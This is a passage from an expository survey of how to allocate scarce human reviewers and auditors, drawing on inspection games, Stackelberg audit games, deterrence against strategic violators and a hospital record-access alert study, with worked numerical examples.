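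In *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints*, Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues (2026) study a limit on how many models an operator can retrain in each round, rather than a shortage of reviewers. Their operator trains the models that might turn out best but uses the one with the best guaranteed performance. An operator with few reviewers might similarly keep cases reviewed for learning separate from cases reviewed to prevent harm, as OLBACID does with its second queue. In Latypov and colleagues' setting, too, outcomes become known in every round.

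### Wrong labels and changing error rates

The methods differ in which complications they include:

| Method | Reviewer errors | Error rates that drift | Unequal severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| OLBACID and COLBACID | Left out | Arrivals and staffing may change, but not the harm within each kind | Included |
| Meta's bandit | Left out | Included, through discounting | Included |
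| Montreuil and colleagues' method | Included, if predictable | Expert corrections and risks must follow fixed models | Left out |

Reviewer errors do more damage when error rates must be learned from reviews, because they distort the estimates as well as the individual decisions. In the running example, the software is wrong about 15% of harassment cases, but reviewers correct only 70% of those errors. A platform that treated their verdicts as the truth would estimate an error rate of 10.5%. More reviews would make this estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 15%.

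The error can also go the other way. If reviewers correct 90% of wrong extremism decisions but overturn 5% of the right ones, they overturn 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of all decisions, more than three times the true error rate of 2%. An operator that has measured both rates with seeded cases can correct for this. If reviewers overturn a share *o* of all decisions and a share *f* of the correct ones, the true error rate is

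*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

For extremism, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. When errors are rare, the correction is sensitive to small mistakes in measuring *f*. A measured *f* of 6% instead of 5% would lower the estimate to less than 1%.

Drift affects KL-PBD most. Its confidence bound depends on the planned number of rounds and the labels collected, so once a level has passed the cut-off, its bound doesn't change until new labels arrive. If the language model then became less accurate at that level, the algorithm could keep returning the model's answers without detecting the drop. Discounting old labels would prevent this but limit how much evidence the operator can accumulate. At ten extremism cases an hour and a discount of 1% an hour, the labels would never count for more than 1,000 cases. KL-PBD's bound requires about 2,200 reviews without an error before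 extremism can go unreviewed, so reviewers would have to keep checking it indefinitely.

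## When the people under review react to the allocation

Error rates can also change because people respond to the review policy. Most of the allocation models so far assume that the mix of cases stays the same whatever the operator reviews. That assumption is reasonable for mammograms or misread invoices, but it fails for fraud, spam and deliberate rule-breaking, because people who break rules for gain prefer to do so where nobody checks.

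The best plan in the running example leaves all 50 misleading claims an hour to the software. If people who spread such claims on purpose notice this, more misleading claims will arrive and the loss of 60 units an hour will grow. The guarantee for the rising admission threshold holds for every sequence of cases, but it only compares a policy with the best plan for the same cases, so it ignores violations that another policy would have discouraged.

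### Two channels and one review

In an *inspection game*, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone obeys a rule they would gain from breaking. Researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion, as von Stengel notes in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014).

Suppose a bank has two payment channels and time for one review. A violator makes one attempt, in either channel. An unreviewed violation costs the bank 10 in the first channel and 2 in the second, and a review prevents the loss. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the violator gains whatever the bank loses.

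| Chance of reviewing the first channel | Loss if the violator uses the first | Loss if the violator uses the second | Loss after the violator's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the bank always reviews the first channel, the violator moves to the second and the bank loses 2. Any predictable choice leaves one channel open, so the best policy is random. If the bank reviews the first channel with probability *q* and the second otherwise, its expected loss is 10(1 − *q*) when the violator uses the first channel and 2*q* when the violator uses the second. The best *q* makes these losses equal, which happens at *q* = 5/6. For severities *a* and *b*, the first channel should get a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the reviews, and the expected loss is *ab*/(*a* + *b*), or about 1.67 here. A third channel with a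 severity of 1 would get no reviews, because a violator would gain less there than the 1.67 available in either of the other two.

In equilibrium the violator also randomises, making five out of six attempts in the second channel. The expected loss in past data would therefore be 1/6 × 10 = 1.67 in the first channel and 5/6 × 2 = 1.67 in the second, so ranking the channels by value would give a tie. A bank that moved all its reviews to the second channel because it had found more violations there would soon lose 10.

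When the mix of cases is fixed, a lower correction rate makes a review less valuable, but when violators can respond, it can be a reason to review more. If reviewers catch only 80% of violations in the first channel, the bank should raise that channel's share of reviews from 5/6 to 100%, because weaker reviews make the channel more attractive to violators.

A team that does many reviews can randomise within each channel. If two channels each receive 600 cases and the team has time for 600 reviews, it can check a random 500 in the first and a random 100 in the second.

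The timing of inspections also has to be unpredictable. Suppose an inspector has one inspection for four nights, and someone wants to break a rule once. This person would lose as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding, and can see whether the inspection has taken place. Von Stengel's formula then gives a 1 in 5 chance of inspecting on the first night. If the inspection is still unused, the chance rises to 1 in 4 on the second night, 1 in 3 on the third and 100% on the fourth.

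### Why commitment helps

In a *Stackelberg game*, one side commits to a policy and the other side sees it before acting. If the policy is random, violators know the probabilities but not which cases the operator will review. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that commitment makes no difference in a zero-sum game. Commitment can help a great deal when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed.

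Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give an example that fits a benefits agency. Half of the claimants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An audit costs the agency 1, and a false claim costs the claimant 4 if an audit exposes it. Someone entitled to 1 who claims 2 can expect 2 − 4*p*, where *p* is the chance of an audit, so lying pays more than honesty when *p* is below 1/4. When *p* rises from just below 1/4 to just above it, the claimants entitled to 1 stop claiming 2, and the agency's net benefit rises from about 0.25 to about 1.88 per claimant.

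If the agency could not commit to auditing, honesty would not last, because auditing honest people would cost money and find nothing, so the agency would stop. In equilibrium without commitment, the agency still audits a quarter of the larger claims, but a third of the people entitled to 1 lie, and the net benefit falls to 1.33. Von Stengel finds the same pattern in sequential inspections. An inspector who commits uses the same random schedule as one who doesn't, but when the inspector commits, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

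An operator that judges reviews by the errors they find will undervalue reviews that deter violations, because those reviews find few of them. If it assigned reviewers using a value ranking based on recent data, it would move them away from these reviews, and the violations would return.

### Too few reviews to deter anyone

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same agency, which has a budget for 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the larger payment and the agency can audit 40% of them, which makes lying unprofitable. But if all 1,000 claim it, the agency can audit only 20%, and lying becomes profitable. Both situations are self-sustaining. Das and colleagues assume that the worse one occurs, and prove that no policy can rule it out unless the budget exceeds 250 audits. If everyone were already honest, about 125 audits would be enough to keep them honest.

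*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) derives a similar threshold for an inspector and a firm that deal with each other repeatedly. If limited capacity keeps the audit rate below the threshold, every strategic firm violates.

Extra audits can therefore be worth more than earlier ones, whereas in the knapsack calculation each further minute of review was worth no more than the one before. Raising the agency's budget from 200 audits to 240 might not change anyone's behaviour, but raising it to 251 could end the lying.

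### Choosing the punishment as well

In *Audit Games* (2013), Blocki, Christin and colleagues let the operator choose both the review probabilities and the punishment. Their main example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patient records without a good reason. The hospital can audit one of *n* targets, and it gives any employee it catches a penalty of *x*. Setting the penalty at *x* also lowers the hospital's own payoff by *a* × *x*, whether or not anyone breaks a rule, because harsh penalties create a fearful workplace.

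Adding this to the two-channel example shows why the problem is hard. The violator can now also do nothing, and each unit of punishment costs the bank 0.3. When both channels are equally attractive, we assume the violator uses the second, which the bank can ensure by reviewing the first slightly more often.

| Punishment | Chance of reviewing the first channel | Loss from violations | Cost of punishment | Total |
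|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.50 | 0.60 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 70% | 1.40 | 1.20 | 2.60 |
| 4.5 | 69% | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Moderate punishment is worse than none, but a punishment of about 4.5 stops violations altogether. A search that starts at zero and continues only while the total falls would miss this solution.

Linear programming easily finds the best review probabilities for a fixed punishment, but trying every punishment on a fine grid could take far too long when high precision matters. Blocki and colleagues instead solve one problem for each of the *n* targets, assuming that this target is the violator's best choice, and keep the best solution. They prove that the operator should review each of the other targets either never or just often enough to make it as attractive to the violator as the assumed choice. Sorting the targets leaves only about *n* ways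 to divide them into these two groups. For each division, the punishment determines all the probabilities, so the computer only has to find the best punishment, using the roots of a polynomial. The method gets as close to the optimum as the operator wants, in a time that grows at most like *n*⁵ for each of the *n* problems.

This result is purely theoretical, and its model allows only one review at a time. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to include several auditors, each able to check only some targets, and a separate punishment for each target.

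Violators respond to the chance of detection multiplied by what they lose when caught, so an operator could use harsher penalties to make up for having fewer reviewers. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that operators should be careful with this approach because audits sometimes accuse honest people. A company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsher penalties and fewer checks than a planner who counts that harm. In the paper's model, total welfare is highest when the company audits just enough to deter violations, and auditing beyond that only adds false accusations.

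### Ordering alerts at a hospital

Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, apply the idea to queues with several types of alert. The auditor sets a maximum budget for each type and then draws an order of types at random. The auditor goes through the types in that order, checking each type's alerts until none are left or its maximum is spent, and stops when the total budget is gone. Potential violators know the maximums and the odds of each order, but not which order the auditor has drawn.

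In a small artificial example with about 19 alerts of four types and a budget of 10 audits, the best policy allowed at most three audits per type. It put the type most rewarding to violators first 53% of the time and the least rewarding type first 47% of the time. The last type usually got about one audit, and violators couldn't predict which type that would be.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard even when only one order is possible. Yan and colleagues therefore start with a few orders, add others that improve the result, and gradually reduce the maximums. On the artificial example, their search for the maximums came within 1% of the best result after trying about 2.5% of the possible combinations.

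They then used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff opened patient files 48.6 million times in 28 workdays. Alerts marked accesses in which the employee and the patient shared a surname, department, address or neighbourhood. Some combinations of these counted as separate types, making seven types in all, which together produced about 420 alerts a day. For a sample of employees and patients with 2,500 possible accesses, the auditor's calculated loss fell to zero at a budget of 90 audits, because no employee would then gain from a violation. In a second test, which used 1,000 credit applications, the loss also fell to zero as the budget grew.

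Checking the most serious alerts first, and as many of them as possible, did very badly in both tests because violators could predict which alert types the auditor would never reach. Choosing the maximums at random and then optimising the order did better than the other simple policies but clearly worse than the full method.

The figure of 90 audits can't serve as a staffing guide because Yan and colleagues invented the payoffs and calculated how employees would react instead of observing them. They set a violator's gain at 10 to 27 and the penalty at 15. At those values, deterring a same-surname violation requires a 36% chance of an audit, and deterring all seven types would take about 180 audits on a day with average alert numbers. The loss may reach zero with fewer audits because alert numbers vary from day to day, or because the sampled employees couldn't trigger every type.

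### How much the models assume about violators

Yan and colleagues assume in their model that violators are fully rational, which they name as a limitation. Someone who underestimates the chance of a review will break rules that a rational person would obey, and an angry employee may not consider the chance at all. A policy therefore needs to make violations unprofitable by some margin.

Operators also rarely know what violators want. Suppose violators in the two-channel example gain 3 in the first channel and 6 in the second, while the bank still loses 10 or 2. The bank could then keep them in the second channel by reviewing the first slightly more than a third of the time, and it would lose about 0.67. But if the bank has misjudged them and they use the first channel, it loses about 6.67. The 5/6 policy loses about 1.67 in either case. An operator that knows its own severities but not the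 violators' gains has good reason to accept this higher loss, because it doesn't depend on which channel violators choose.

The commitment models also assume that violators know the review probabilities. Blocki and colleagues consider this a sound security principle because a policy that works when everyone knows it doesn't depend on secrecy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a broad class of security games, the best policy to announce is also an equilibrium policy when attackers can't observe it, so the defender doesn't need to know whether they can. The class includes the scheduling of police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, where such a system was in use. The result can fail when an attacker strikes several targets at once, as spammers usually do.

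### When most errors are honest

Many wrong decisions involve no violator. Software removes harmless posts, people share false claims that they believe, and customers make unusual but genuine payments. Moving reviewers doesn't change where these cases occur, so ranking them by value per minute of review remains the right method. Reviewing cases at random to deter violators takes time away from that work.

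In the running example, checking a random 10% of misleading claims would take 50 minutes an hour away from spam and harassment cases, where reviewers prevent 12.2 units of loss in that time. Checking the five claims would prevent 3.6 units, so total loss would rise by 8.6 units. The random checks would make up for that increase only if they deterred about three of the 20 misleading claims that arrive each hour.

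Reviewers correct 60% of errors in this category, so a misleading claim would have a 6% chance of being caught. People who expect to gain from such a claim would be deterred only if the penalty were about 16 times the gain. Removing the post is a small penalty. Closing a valuable account might be enough, but people who believe what they post would not be deterred at any rate of review.

A mixed population therefore needs both methods, in proportions that depend on the category. Fraud and organised spam justify a minimum random review rate if the operator can impose a meaningful penalty. The remaining time should go to the cases with the highest value per minute. Some violations will continue even under the best policy. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when people differ in how much they lose from being caught, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them.

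An operator can estimate the deterrent effect by raising the rate of random review in some markets and comparing violations there with those in markets where the rate is unchanged. It should compare the share of randomly reviewed cases that are violations, not the total number found, because more review can find more violations even if fewer occur. The comparison would overstate the benefit if violators moved to the other markets.
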